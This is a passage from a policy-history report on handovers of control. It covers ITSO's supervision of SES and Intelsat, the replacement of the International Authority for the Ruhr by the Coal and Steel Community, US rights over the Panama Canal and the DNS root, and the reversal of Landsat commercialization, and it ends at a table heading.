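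ITSO now hopes to become SES's partner as well as its supervisor. The working group recommends more cooperation, noting that the similar body for Eutelsat has revised its agreement with that company seven times since 2001. Inmarsat's supervisor receives its whole budget at the beginning of the year. Good relations clearly help, and SES, as a listed company, must publish more than Intelsat did under its last owners. But an organization that depends on a company's goodwill for its budget has a reason not to criticize that company. ITSO might do better to ask its members for a small reserve. The entire 2026 budget, divided equally, would cost each member about $9,000.

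#### ITSO's present status

The treaty guaranteed ITSO's existence for twelve years, and its members have since kept it going. In 2012 they extended it until 18 July 2021. The next ordinary Assembly after 2018 met in June 2022, after that date had passed, and the members decided that the treaty "shall continue in effect". ITSO's summary of that decision gives no new end date.

There is no sign of a decision to close ITSO. Its Assembly met again in Washington from 30 September to 2 October 2026, with a strategic plan up to 2028 on the agenda. ITSO's *Tentative Agenda* (2025) also included possible changes to the agreement with SES and a legal opinion on why the company could not reject that agreement in bankruptcy. Trend's *Azerbaijan re-elected to ITSO Advisory Committee* (2026) reports that the members filled seats on the advisory committee until 2028.

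But by October 2025 the lifeline contract, one of the tools ITSO was created to supervise, had been out of force for at least three years. The company must still serve its lifeline customers under the Core Principles, but those customers no longer have a contract that sets a price. The Director General has recommended "appropriate measures" to fill the gap, without saying what they should be.

### Did anyone still need the promise?

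In *Communication Breakdown?* (2005), the law professor Katkin examined the risks of privatization, including lifeline prices, the loss of subsidies and a possible bankruptcy. He was also concerned that the United States might cut off countries it disliked once the satellites came under American law. He concluded that this was unlikely, because American law strongly protected the system's ability to serve every country, and American commitments in the World Trade Organization would make it difficult for Congress to change that law. He therefore did not expect privatization to undermine global connectivity.

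His conclusion has held up fairly well. Intelsat kept its satellites running through bankruptcy, and no country appears to have lost its international connections because of the conversion. But he relied more on US law and trade commitments than on ITSO, and later events support him on this. ITSO's arbitration produced no ruling, while the FCC's conditions survived the bankruptcy and the sale to SES.

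Others can argue that competition did more than either. Undersea cables had taken much of Intelsat's telephone business before 2001, and many companies now sell satellite capacity. *The Intelsat–SES merger is a milestone for the satcom industry*, by the consultancy Analysys Mason, estimated that SES and Intelsat together would have about 30 percent of the market for leased capacity on wide-beam satellites, which cover whole regions, leaving the rest to rivals. Constellations of satellites in low orbits are another alternative. ITSO acknowledges that other operators offer global coverage, but replies that none of them has promised to keep it available to lifeline users.

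The market share is a worldwide average, however, so it is weak evidence about conditions in the countries the promise was for. A small island may have one cable and few satellite companies willing to deal with it. Tonga's only international cable broke in January 2022 when an undersea volcano erupted, and repairs took about five weeks. Several satellite operators helped to restore the country's connections in the meantime, so the case supports a guarantee of emergency capacity better than it supports a guarantee from Intelsat.

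The best evidence would be a list of the countries that still depend on SES and Intelsat, with the prices they pay. Intelsat had agreed to supply the information for such a list as part of the bargain. ITSO reported that the information Intelsat provided in 2025 was too limited to tell whether the company had met its public duties. The working group has since proposed that the United States and Britain tell ITSO twice a year which regions each satellite serves and which frequencies are idle. That would show where service is possible, but ITSO would still need prices to know whether a poor country could afford it.

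## How did the Ruhr Authority give way to the Coal and Steel Community?

The European Coal and Steel Community, which succeeded the International Authority for the Ruhr, was a public body with its own court and assembly. The six governments that closed the Authority left no supervisor like ITSO in place.

### Why the Allies controlled the Ruhr

The Ruhr's mines and steelworks had armed Germany in both world wars, so the Allies began to plan the district's future before the second ended. The harshest proposal, named after the US Treasury secretary Henry Morgenthau, would have removed the Ruhr's factories within six months of the end of the fighting, closed its mines and put the area under an international agency that would keep industry from returning. Ophüls (1951), an official in West Germany's Justice Ministry, writes in *Von der Ruhrbehörde zum Schumanplan* that the Allies never seriously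 tried this. Ophüls notes that they dismantled many plants and capped German steel output at 5.3 million tons a year, but in setting a cap they assumed that the Ruhr would go on working. At the end of 1947 they nearly doubled the cap.

France had the most to fear from a German recovery. Germany had invaded it three times since 1870, and French steelmakers needed coke, a fuel made from coal, which the Ruhr could supply. French ministers wanted to send that coke west so that steelmaking would grow in France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg rather than in Germany. The United States and Britain wanted a West German state that could support itself, and they accepted an authority for the Ruhr largely to get French consent to that state. These three governments and those of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg settled the authority's terms in London in December 1948 and signed the agreement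 in April 1949. The Soviet Union, which occupied eastern Germany, took no part in the talks and condemned them.

### Powers and votes

Under the *Agreement for an International Authority for the Ruhr*, the Authority set the minimum amounts of coal, coke and steel that the Ruhr had to make available for export, after taking Germany's "essential needs" into account. It could also order an end to German transport rates, prices, quotas or tariffs that unfairly impeded other countries' access to these products. To check compliance, it could demand reports, question witnesses and examine company records.

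The Authority could not enforce its decisions itself. While the occupation lasted, the occupying powers' representatives in Germany carried them out. Afterwards the West German government would have to do so, and if it failed, the six signatory governments could vote, without Germany, to declare it in default.

Under the agreement, the Authority might also have taken over other tasks when the occupation ended, including preventing excessive concentrations of ownership, excluding people who had furthered the Nazis' aggressive plans, and checking that investment served the agreement's purposes. The governments never settled how these powers would work, and the Authority never received them.

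Britain, France, the United States and Germany had three votes each, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had one each. Most decisions needed eight of the fifteen votes, so the three occupying powers could carry almost anything if they agreed. Germany's votes could be decisive if they disagreed. For example, the Americans, British and Germans could outvote France and the three smaller countries by nine to six, so Ophüls's conclusion that Germany's votes could never be decisive was slightly too strong. But Germany had only a fifth of the votes in a body that regulated only German production, and it was supposed to bear a fifth of the expenses.

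The checks on the Authority were weak. It reported to its member governments once a year, and any two of them could complain that it had departed from its purposes. A complaint obliged the members to consult one another, but it could go to arbitration or a court only if they agreed. No parliament supervised the Authority, and a Ruhr mining company that objected to an export quota could not challenge it in court.

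### How West Germany joined

When West Germany formed a government in September 1949, the occupying powers were still casting its votes at the Authority, where it had only an observer. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer wanted West Germany to take up its seat. The opposition thought joining would bind the country by treaty to a one-sided system and make a truly European one harder to achieve.

The Allies were prepared to take the synthetic oil plants and most of the synthetic rubber equipment off the dismantling list if Adenauer's government agreed to join the Authority and gave assurances on security. In the Petersberg Protocol of 22 November 1949, his government declared that it would apply to join, and the Allies agreed to attach no special conditions. West Germany joined on 16 December 1949, according to *Instelling van een Internationaal Orgaan voor het Ruhrgebied* (1951) in the Dutch government's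 treaty bulletin, the Tractatenblad.

The two governments described this step differently. The Dutch bulletin records an accession under Article 31 of the agreement. Ophüls says that Bonn was only using a right it had under occupation law, which bound Germany anyway. The difference mattered because Germany could more easily object to terms imposed under occupation than to those of a treaty it had joined. By his account, no Allied government argued that Germany was bound by its own promise.

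### Security for France, servitude for Germany

France regarded the Authority as a safeguard against German rearmament and a guarantee of fuel. A January 1949 article in Le Monde went further, arguing that the Ruhr agreement was a stage between an occupied and an independent Germany and that France was moving toward European federalism, according to CVCE's *The International Authority for the Ruhr*, a guide to documents from a Luxembourg archive on European integration.

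The same guide lists a March 1950 article in which the Süddeutsche Zeitung explained German discontent and called the Authority the "Six-Power Watchdog". Ophüls makes the complaint most carefully. He accepted that countries that share a market should share scarce coal, but objected that the agreement made Germany share in bad times without giving it anything in return in good ones.

When coal was scarce in Europe, the Authority could require the Ruhr to export a fixed amount even if German homes and factories went short. But if there was a surplus, France and Belgium could use tariffs and quotas to keep out Ruhr coal and protect their own mines, so the Ruhr would have to cut production and lay off miners. Critics said this turned the Ruhr into a "buffer" for other countries' industry.

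The rule against discrimination was one-sided in the same way. It barred German sellers from discriminating against foreign buyers but did not bar foreign governments from discriminating against German sellers. Even the official languages, English and French, caused offense, because the Authority sat in Germany and dealt only with German production.

Ophüls wrote this in the West German government's bulletin while parliament was considering the treaty that would replace the Authority, so he had a reason to make the old system look bad. But the text of the agreement supports his account, because its duties fall almost entirely on Germany. He was also fairly generous about the Authority's conduct, noting that it never used its rights over steel production or foreign-owned property and was cautious about discrimination. The coal export quotas caused most of the bitterness, and he conceded that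 the Authority had imposed them during a general European shortage.

Karl Arnold, the premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, which includes the Ruhr, proposed an alternative before the Authority existed. In a radio address on New Year's Day 1949, he suggested that Germany, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg manage their basic industries together. Coming from an occupied country, the proposal could easily look like an attempt to escape control. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, later said that for political reasons only France could have made such a suggestion.

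### The Schuman Plan

On 9 May 1950 Schuman proposed placing all French and German coal and steel under a common High Authority, in an organization open to other European countries. The High Authority's decisions would bind France as well as Germany. In the declaration, republished by the Robert Schuman Foundation, he also promised ways to appeal against these decisions and a United Nations representative who would report on the new body twice a year. The final treaty replaced this representative with a general duty to keep the UN informed.

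The plan came from Jean Monnet, who ran France's industrial modernization program. In a paper dated six days before the declaration, *Problems arising from the establishment of an International High Authority*, Monnet (1950) discussed what to do about the existing controls. He thought the plan would need British and American consent because Germany had no power to conclude international agreements about the Ruhr by itself. He proposed keeping the Allied controls at first, even if that meant non-Germans might have to represent Germany on the High Authority. He expected the High Authority to make the old controls redundant as it began to work, and he considered this the only kind of replacement Germans would accept.

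Monnet also set aside the question of ownership. The High Authority would govern companies whether they belonged to a state, private shareholders or trustees. This made agreement easier because the governments could sign before Germany settled who owned the Ruhr's mines.

Under the new bargain, West Germany would get equal status and an end to the Authority. France would lose its special rights over the Ruhr, which it was likely to lose soon anyway, but would gain access to German coal on terms the Germans had accepted. In return, France would put its own steelworks and iron ore under the same rules.

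#### The American part

The US government did not endorse the plan at once. Secretary of State Acheson (1950) cabled on 10 May that France deserved credit for a far-reaching effort at reconciliation, but that it was too early to approve a scheme that might turn out to be a cartel, a group of producers who agree to limit output and keep prices up. When he met Schuman and the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, in London the next day, he welcomed the proposal but warned that it would do harm if it led to restrictions on trade. The US State Department's *The United States Delegation at the Tripartite Foreign Ministers Meeting* (1950) also records his estimate that the Allies would have great influence over Germany for only another eighteen months to two years, which he wanted to use to tie the country to the West.

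American officials then used their position in Germany to protect the bargain. The French feared that steel companies which owned coal mines would expand while everyone else was short of coal. In February 1951 John McCloy, the US high commissioner, raised this objection with Adenauer and said he agreed with it. The Allies also wanted to abolish the agency that sold all the Ruhr's coal, and the German miners' union fought to keep it. The State Department's published papers for 1951 include a chapter titled *Efforts by the United States to assure the completion and ratification* of the plan.

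### Could both bodies exist at once?

Schuman told his colleagues in London that his proposal did not change the Authority's functions, but that somebody would have to study whether the Authority and the proposed Community could coexist. By the autumn, the six countries negotiating the Community's treaty had drafted enough of it for French officials to try to answer this. Their anonymous memorandum, CVCE's *Note on the relationship between the International Authority for the Ruhr* (1950), compared the two bodies power by power and concluded that coexistence was "neither possible nor necessary".

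The officials thought the Authority could not exist alongside the Community, because both would govern the same German coal and steel, with Germany an equal in the Community but a subordinate under the Authority. To decide whether the Authority was still necessary, they asked whether France would lose any protection without it. They found that the draft treaty let the new institutions share out coal and steel in a shortage, ban discrimination, gather information and prevent the old industrial combines from re-forming. Some of these powers were stronger than the Authority's. The draft did not provide for the protection of foreign property, demilitarization or the exclusion of Nazis. The officials suggested that the Allied High Commission, which supervised West Germany for the occupying powers, should keep these powers until a peace settlement.

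The officials' one condition was that there be no gap in the power to allocate German coal and stop discrimination, so the Authority's work should end when the new market opened. They also noted that France could not end the Authority alone. Article 33 let the three occupying powers terminate the agreement after consulting the other signatories, but the officials read it, together with some agreed minutes, as requiring the consent of all six. Monnet asked to choose when France would tell the Germans that it was ready to end the Ruhr system, presumably because the promise would be most useful late in the negotiations.

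### The price of a German signature

To get the Germans to sign the Community's treaty, France had to promise in April 1951 that it would press for the abolition of the Allied controls, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Schuman Treaty* (1951), a secret memorandum from Foreign Secretary Herbert Morrison to the British Cabinet. The six countries signed on 18 April.

Britain wanted France to say less. In the UK Foreign Office's earlier paper *Schuman Plan* (1951), Morrison suspected the French of seeking credit in Germany at their allies' expense. On 16 April ministers asked him to persuade France to promise only discussions. He got the announcement postponed and the letter reworded to make it clearer that Britain had not committed itself. By late May he thought resistance was pointless. The United States fully agreed with France, and any sign of an Allied quarrel could have harmed Adenauer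 when he took the treaty to parliament.

Morrison therefore advised the Cabinet to accept the end of the Authority. He argued that Britain had no interest in keeping it and that the new High Authority would take over its main job of dividing German coal between home use and export. The controls on heavy industry were also getting harder to enforce. German mills were already exceeding the nominal limit of 11.1 million tons of steel a year, partly because steel for Western defense did not count toward it.

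There was still room for bargaining. The Fondation Jean Monnet's catalogue entry *Autorité internationale de la Ruhr* lists news agency dispatches from 1951. One reported that Britain would agree to abolish the Authority only if West Germany delivered the scrap metal it had promised, and another that West Germany might leave the Authority. The headlines alone don't prove that either threat was official, but they suggest that neither side took the outcome for granted.

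### When did the Authority end?

Published sources give conflicting dates for the agreement that ended the Authority. CVCE's *Agreement relating to the suspension of the activities of the International Authority* (1952) says that the governments signed it on 27 May 1952, but that cannot be right, because the page takes its text from a French publication of 20 March 1952. The six founders of the Community signed a treaty for a European army in Paris on 27 May, which may explain the mistake.

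The UK Foreign Office's *Termination of the Functions of the International Authority for the Ruhr* (1952) prints both treaty documents, and the second has the date 25 July 1952 beside each of its six signatures. The agreement came into force on signature. *Instelling van een Internationaal Orgaan voor het Ruhrgebied* (1953), in the Dutch bulletin Tractatenblad, gives the same date and also records when the Ruhr agreement lapsed.

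| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 October 1951 | The Authority's six signatory governments approve a draft agreement to end it and promise to sign as soon as the Community's treaty is in force |
| 23 July 1952 | The Community's treaty comes into force |
| 25 July 1952 | The six governments sign the termination agreement, with small changes to the draft |
| 10 February 1953 | The Community opens its common market for coal, and the Ruhr agreement lapses |

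The Authority therefore continued for more than six months after its successor began, losing its powers in stages. Its reserve powers over ownership and investment ended when the new treaty took effect. It stopped dividing German output when the High Authority became responsible for sharing out scarce coal and steel. Its power over discrimination was to last until the coal market opened, unless the High Authority decided earlier that it was no longer needed.

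Under Article 7 of the termination agreement, the Community's High Authority fixed the dates on which these stages depended, and France undertook to pass them on to the Ruhr Authority. The Ruhr Authority had no say in when it would close, whereas in the domain name system NTIA judged for itself whether ICANN was ready. The High Authority could have claimed to be ready too soon, but four of the six signatory governments belonged to the Community and would have suffered if the coal supply had broken down.

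The order of signing also helped, because the October 1951 protocol would not have obliged anyone to end the Authority if any of the parliaments had rejected the Community's treaty. Germans who disliked the Authority therefore had a reason to vote for the treaty, and France kept its old protection until it had the new one. Rejection was quite possible, since the French parliament blocked the treaty for a European army in 1954.

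### Old and new controls compared

| | Ruhr Authority | Coal and Steel Community |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Belgium, Britain, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany | Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany |
| Whose output | The Ruhr's | Every member's |
| Who decides | Government representatives, normally by eight votes of fifteen | A High Authority of nine, with the Council of Ministers' consent for some decisions |
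| In a shortage | Sets minimum exports from the Ruhr | Ministers share out output unanimously; if they cannot agree, the High Authority decides |
| In a glut | No powers | Can limit production in all member countries |
| Discrimination | Can stop German practices | Prohibits it by all members, and by buyers as well as sellers |
| Courts | None; arbitration only if members agree | A Court of Justice can annul decisions |
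| Parliamentary control | None | An Assembly can dismiss the whole High Authority |
| Funding | Governments, in proportion to their votes | A levy on coal and steel companies |
| Duration | Until a peace settlement for Germany | Fifty years |

The Authority could also allocate German output at any time, whereas the Community could do so only in a real shortage, after following a set procedure that the court could review.

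The Community did much better on the accountability test, at least on paper. Governments and companies could challenge the High Authority in court, although the judges could not normally review its assessment of the economy. The Assembly, whose members came from national parliaments, could force the entire High Authority to resign by a two-thirds vote, but it could not remove individual members or choose the replacements. Time's *Western Europe* described the structure as a set of checks and balances against domination by one nation, and noted that no more than two of the High Authority's nine members could come from the same country.

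The rule on shortages limited German equality in a less obvious way. According to the French note, no single country could block an allocation with a veto, because the High Authority would then decide by itself. In May 1951 French officials told the British and Americans that they had West Germany in mind, which was not yet in NATO. They did not want it to hold back coal and steel that Western defense needed. The rule applied to every member, however, so France could not veto an allocation either.

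The duty to share the burden of a glut, whose absence from the old agreement Ophüls had strongly regretted, proved hard to use. When unsold coal piled up in 1958 and 1959, the High Authority proposed limiting production and imports across the Community, but the governments of France, Italy and West Germany refused. By then the German government seems to have valued its freedom from the High Authority more than the protection Ophüls had praised.

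### What Britain and the United States gave up

Britain and the United States together held six of the Authority's fifteen votes, and they had none in the Community. Britain had more to lose economically because it wanted German scrap for its steelworks, and the Community would control scrap as well as coal and steel. In a shortage, members could put one another's needs ahead of those of outsiders. Denmark and Switzerland, which also bought German coal, had the same worry, but they had never had a vote in the Authority.

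The number of votes overstates the loss. The Authority depended on German cooperation, which was declining, and on an occupation that the Allies already intended to end. In his memorandum, Morrison described Britain as giving up weak controls that it could use in return for stronger ones that it could not. He expected the High Authority's supervision of investment to be the best long-term check on German steel capacity, particularly since France would have a large influence on it.

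The two countries kept some of their powers in 1952. The UK Foreign Office (1951) records French assurances that the Allied High Commission would finish breaking up the Ruhr's coal and steel combines, and that the Allies would keep control over what German industry made from finished steel. These powers lasted until the occupation ended in 1955. Britain signed an association agreement with the Community in 1954 and became a full member in 1973. Membership again gave it a share in decisions about German coal, and put its own industry under the same rules.

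### The Community's own end

French officials who compared the two bodies in 1950 noted that the Authority had no fixed end date, whereas the new treaty would last fifty years. The treaty expired on 23 July 2002. By then the Community had little separate existence. Its High Authority had merged in 1967 with the executives of the European Economic Community and the European Atomic Energy Community to form a single Commission, which continued to oversee coal and steel after the treaty expired, under the general rules of the European Community.

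Only the money needed a new arrangement. The Community had built up reserves from half a century of levies on coal and steel companies. The member states could have returned these to the companies or divided them among their treasuries. In a protocol to the Treaty of Nice, signed in 2001, they chose to transfer the assets and debts to the European Community and to spend the income only on research for the coal and steel industries. The Nice treaty would not be in force when the coal and steel treaty expired, so the governments adopted a separate decision in February 2002 to cover the gap.

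The resulting Research Fund for Coal and Steel reserves the money for the sector that paid it, which is a fair answer to the companies' claim. It does less for the mining towns that had lost jobs. The fund was still paying for research after the last coal mine in the Ruhr, at Bottrop, closed in December 2018.

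## Can a former steward take control back?

When six governments closed the Ruhr Authority in 1952, the occupying powers kept some of their controls over German industry for another three years. Other former stewards have also kept some power, whether a legal right to return, practical influence or the power to coerce. A legal right to return comes from a clause in a treaty or contract that lets the steward resume control. A steward has practical influence if the successor still needs something from it, such as a license or its business. It has the power to coerce if it can make the successor give way, whether or not the law allows it.

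### The treaty with no end date

The treaty that set the schedule for handing over the Panama Canal expired in 1999, but its companion, the *Treaty concerning the Permanent Neutrality and Operation of the Panama Canal*, is permanent. It requires Panama to keep the canal open, treat every nation's ships "on terms of entire equality" and charge just and reasonable tolls. Under Article V, only Panama may operate the canal or keep military forces in the country. The United States may send its warships through "expeditiously", whatever they carry.

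The US Senate attached several changes when it approved the treaty in March 1978. Panama accepted them and added a statement of its own.

| Addition | Effect |
|---|---|
| US amendment to Article IV | Each country must defend the canal against threats to its neutrality, but the United States gets no right to intervene in Panama's internal affairs |
| US amendment to Article VI | In an emergency, the two countries' warships go to the head of the line |
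| DeConcini condition | If the canal closes or something interferes with its operations, either country may act independently to reopen it, including with military force in Panama |
| Condition on troops | The two countries may agree to station American forces in Panama after 1999 |
| US understanding of Article IV | Either country may act alone against a threat, and decides for itself what counts as one |
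| Panama's understanding | Any such action must respect the charters of the United Nations and the Organization of American States |

Senator Dennis DeConcini of Arizona proposed the condition named after him, and President Carter accepted it because he needed DeConcini's vote. The condition applies despite Article V and does not define interference, so a strike or a riot might qualify. The United States could take whatever steps it thought necessary.

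Still, the condition is much narrower than a right to take back control. It lets the United States reopen the canal or restore its operations, and that reason for being there ends once ships are moving again. American engineers might run the locks for a while, but nothing in the text lets the United States keep the locks. The amendment to Article IV also bars American action directed against Panama's territorial integrity or political independence.

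Panama's understanding limits the condition further. The UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state, and the articles Panama cited from the Charter of the Organization of American States forbid intervention and even temporary military occupation. An American lawyer could reply that Panama consented to force in advance by accepting the condition, and a Panamanian lawyer could answer that the UN Charter takes precedence over other treaties. The Neutrality Treaty names no court or arbitrator to settle the argument, so each government interprets the treaty for itself.

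### The American demands since 2025

In his inaugural address on 20 January 2025, President Trump said that China was operating the Panama Canal, that Panama was overcharging American ships, and that the United States was "taking it back". Two weeks earlier he had refused to rule out military or economic pressure. In February, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Panama's president, José Raúl Mulino, that Trump had preliminarily concluded that Chinese influence over the canal area threatened the canal and violated the Neutrality Treaty. Rubio said the United States would take measures to protect its rights unless Panama made immediate changes.

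This reading relies on the American understanding that each country decides for itself what counts as a threat. Mulino replied that the canal was and would remain Panama's, and his government reminded the United Nations of the ban on threats of force. On Panama's reading, neutrality means equal passage for every country's ships, and the Panama Canal Authority provides it.

Panama has the better argument about ownership. Even if it had broken the Neutrality Treaty, the usual remedy for a serious breach is to suspend or end the treaty. Ending a treaty does not reverse what the parties have already done, and the United States gave up the canal under a separate agreement, the Panama Canal Treaty, which both sides carried out in full. By ending the Neutrality Treaty, the United States would also lose its warships' priority and its agreed right to defend the canal.

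Panama also has the stronger case on tolls. In February 2025 the US State Department announced that American government ships would no longer pay to use the canal, but the Authority denied agreeing to this. The treaty entitles American warships to quick passage but requires ships to pay tolls to transit. Its negotiators could have exempted American warships, since they let the United States continue to offer free passage to Colombia's.

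The United States did gain some military access. In April 2025 the two governments signed a memorandum that let American forces train at Panamanian facilities, including some former American bases, but did not give them a permanent base. The Neutrality Treaty allows such arrangements only with Panama's consent, and many Panamanians suspected that their government had consented under threat.

### The two ports

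The American complaint about China mostly concerned two container ports at either end of the canal, Balboa on the Pacific and Cristóbal on the Atlantic. Panama Ports Company, 90 percent owned by the Hong Kong conglomerate CK Hutchison, had run them under a concession granted in 1997. The two ports handled 38 percent of Panama's container traffic in 2025. ABC Color's *Piden elevar estándares de concesiones portuarias en Panamá* (2026) notes that the ports are not part of the canal administratively or operationally.

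The treaty leaves a little more room for argument because it defines "Canal" to include the entrances and the adjacent territorial sea. A terminal operator could conceivably watch warships or obstruct a channel. But the definition does not mention the ports, and nobody appears to have shown that CK Hutchison ever delayed a ship passing through the canal.

In March 2025 CK Hutchison announced that it would sell its stake to American investors. Critics in China called this a betrayal, and the signing was delayed while China's market regulator reviewed the deal. The deal had stalled by February 2026, according to *CK Hutchison смята контрола на Панама върху пристанищата на канала за "незаконен"* (2026), an article in the Bulgarian business publication Banker.

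By then Panama had found another way to remove the company. Its comptroller had begun an audit of Panama Ports Company in January 2025, the month Trump took office. A year later Panama's Supreme Court ruled the concession unconstitutional, finding that it harmed the country's sovereignty and that its economic terms disadvantaged the state. The ruling took effect on 23 February 2026, and the government took over the terminals. The Maritime Executive's *China and Hutchison Condemn “Illegal Takeover” of Port Terminals* (2026) reported that Panama gave 18-month contracts to subsidiaries of two European shipping companies, Maersk at Balboa and MSC at Cristóbal. Mulino plans to offer each port separately to a long-term operator.

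CK Hutchison calls the takeover illegal. Its subsidiary had already begun arbitration under the concession contract, and ABC Color put the claim over the two ports at $2 billion. In August 2026 CK Hutchison began a second case, under an investment protection treaty, asking for more than $1.5 billion (Newsroom Panama's *China Via CK Hutchison is Claiming More than $1.5 Billion from Panama* (2026)). In September José Ramón Icaza, Panama's minister for canal affairs, said the Panama Canal Authority was not considering running the ports itself (La Prensa's *Canal descarta asumir la administración de los puertos de Balboa y Cristóbal* (2026)).

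A Hong Kong company therefore left the ports, but the United States gained no control over them or the canal. It's difficult to say how much American pressure contributed. The court gave domestic reasons, and Panamanians had criticized the concession for years, but Trump's threats probably affected how quickly Panama acted. If they did, Panama may end up paying for American pressure, since the arbitration claims are against Panama.

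### What the United States still holds in the domain name system

No treaty governs what the United States may do about the domain name system. The root operates under private contracts and memoranda instead of international law, according to *The Public Interest and the Root*, a CircleID commentary. The US government has no contractual right to resume its old role, because its contract with ICANN expired in 2016. But it also never promised other countries that it would stay out, whereas it did make that promise to Panama.

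The US government's main source of power over the domain name system is that ICANN is a California corporation. ICANN must obey American courts and laws, and it needs licenses from the US Treasury for some dealings with countries under sanctions. In 2016 a federal appeals court considered whether victims of terrorism could collect judgments against Iran, North Korea and Syria by seizing those countries' top-level domains from ICANN. The US government opposed the seizure and the court refused it, partly to protect other people who relied on the domains. The court ruled two months before the transition, and ICANN remained subject to American courts afterwards.

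Congress could probably order ICANN to submit root zone changes for government approval again. A president acting alone would have more trouble, since he would need to find a law that gave him the power. Either order would bind ICANN but not the rest of the world. Networks choose which root servers to consult when they look up names, and foreign governments could tell theirs to use different ones. The United States could therefore regain its approval role, but the role could lose much of its value.

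The Commerce Department also still has an agreement with Verisign about .com, the largest top-level domain, with more than 150 million names. The department removed the root zone from this agreement in 2016, so it now gives no power over other domains. Its main practical effect is a legal limit on Verisign's prices, and it gives the department no power over ICANN. Under a 2018 amendment, Verisign may raise the wholesale price of a .com name by up to 7 percent in each of the last four years of every six-year period. The agreement renews automatically unless the department objects, and it renewed in 2024.

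#### The root servers

American agencies also run three of the thirteen root servers, which distribute the root zone. The thirteen servers are now thirteen addresses, served by more than 2,000 machines around the world. They have twelve operators, because Verisign runs two. The minutes of ICANN (2026) list NASA, the Defense Information Systems Agency and the Army Research Laboratory among the operators. Nine of the twelve are American organizations, counting ICANN itself.

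This power is smaller than it sounds. In ICANN's *GAC Meeting with the RSSAC* (2026), Jeff Osborn, who chairs the operators' advisory committee, told governments that the computers that look up names find at least 90 percent of answers in their own memory. Most other requests go straight to the servers for a particular domain, and a few percent at most reach the root. Verisign also signs the root zone cryptographically, so other computers can detect an altered copy. ICANN's chief executive, Kurtis Lindqvist, met the committee the next day and called the belief that root servers control the internet a myth, according to ICANN's *Joint Meeting* (2026).

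### A plan to supervise the root server operators

The root server operators answer to no common authority. In 2015 their advisory committee began to ask who held them accountable, and in 2018 it proposed a new structure. ICANN's board set up a working group to develop the idea, and all twelve operators took part. The group's chair, Verd, who works for Verisign, sent the board the result, *Root Server System Governance Working Group (GWG) Deliverables* (Verd, 2026), on 20 February 2026.

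According to RIPE NCC (2025), a European operator, the plan would create a council with one vote for each operator and twelve for the companies and organizations that run top-level domains. ICANN's *The Root Server System Governance Structure* (2026) lists the "designation and removal" of operators among the council's functions. A body created by ICANN might therefore be able to remove the US military as an operator, a job it has done for decades.

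Michael Palage, an attorney with long experience of ICANN, warned on CircleID that the board was heading for a confrontation with the Trump administration, and that the president might respond with an order to reclaim the IANA functions. His article, *ICANN's Ultimate Demise?*, appeared shortly before ICANN's March meeting in Mumbai. This is speculation, but a successor could plausibly provoke its former steward by trying to supervise what the steward had kept.

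ICANN's documents describe a more distant danger. In ICANN's *Presenting the Functional Model for Root Server System Governance* (2026), the transcript of a session in Mumbai, Verd said that the board would not act on the report during the meeting or immediately afterwards. He explained that the council would develop in three phases and have no authority until the last:

1. In the initiation phase, the operators and registries set up the council and join it voluntarily.
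2. In the establishment phase, the council works out its procedures, finances and membership rules.
3. In the governance phase, it gains the power to make decisions.

The report also has no procedure for removing an operator. Verd expected operators to eventually sign contracts with performance standards, and a breach could then lead to removal. But the council would have to write those standards, and the three American agencies would have three of its 24 votes. When asked what would happen if an operator refused to join, Verd said that the board would have to consider this, so it remains unclear what would happen if one of the American agencies refused.

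The board has shown little urgency. Its chair thanked the group without committing the board to anything (Sinha, 2026, *Root Server System Governance Working Group Final Report and Deliverables*). According to ICANN's status page, *Rec 3*, its staff were preparing an implementation plan for the board to consider. The minutes of the advisory committee's 9 June meeting recorded "no updates" on the report.

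### Landsat: a handover that the government reversed

The United States took back control of Landsat, a series of satellites that have photographed the earth's land surface since 1972. Farmers, oil companies, scientists and governments used the images, and in the early 1980s officials thought a private company could sell them at a profit. In 1984 Congress passed a law to commercialize the system. The Earth Observation Satellite Company (EOSAT), a joint venture of Hughes and RCA, took over Landsats 4 and 5 in October 1985, according to a timeline from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

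Under the 1984 law, the government kept ownership of the system and subsidized EOSAT, the operator, for a few years, as Resources' *Remote Sensing of Earth from Space* explains. Sales were supposed to grow enough to support the business, but they didn't.

Part of the trouble was competition from France, which launched its first SPOT satellite in 1986 and sold its pictures, according to U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission histories. The Pentagon's rules to keep Landsat's images from being militarily useful did not apply to the French. Landsat's best images showed details about 30 meters across, while SPOT's could show details of 10 meters, so news organizations that wanted to look at military sites went to SPOT.

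Many of Landsat's benefits could not be sold to anybody in particular. An oil company will pay for an image that helps it find a deposit, but nobody has a commercial reason to buy a continuous record of the world's forests for future scientists. When EOSAT raised the price of an image to as much as $4,400, many researchers bought fewer or stopped buying them. The company still depended on public agencies as customers, though the government had hoped to stop paying. In 1989 the money for operating the satellites ran out and officials ordered EOSAT to switch them off, but the government then found emergency funds.

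American forces used the images to make maps in the 1991 Gulf War, which gave the government another reason to want a reliable supply. By 1992 analysts at the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, saw a consensus forming that the public sector should fund and manage the next satellite, Landsat 7. That October Congress passed the *Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992*, which repealed the 1984 law and put NASA and the Defense Department in charge of the program. Congress found that full commercialization was impossible "within the foreseeable future" but kept it as a long-term goal. It also found that uncertainty about funding and organization had put the system's future in doubt.

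The government could reverse course because it still owned the satellites and paid many of the bills. Its contractor was American, so it didn't need a foreign state's consent, and Congress could change the arrangement by law. The United States could not take back the Panama Canal so simply, because Panama owns it.

Even so, the return was slow. The government had to negotiate with EOSAT over the data from the older satellites. Landsat 6, which EOSAT had developed under the old arrangement, failed during its launch in October 1993, and Landsat 7 did not reach orbit until 1999. EOSAT's successor, Space Imaging, operated Landsats 4 and 5 until mid-2001, almost nine years after Congress decided to end the experiment. The government later made all the images free, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Landsat*, which noted that Congress might consider privatization again.

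## Did the handovers broaden accountability or privatize it?

The US government could end the Landsat experiment because it still owned the satellites. A steward that has permanently given up control cannot correct its successor, so someone else must have that power. A handover broadens accountability if more of the people who depend on a resource, or who entrusted it to the steward, gain the power to remove its controllers or overturn their decisions. It privatizes accountability if those powers pass to investors, or to private groups that answer to nobody else.

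The accountability test gives these answers for each controller, in order of handover date:

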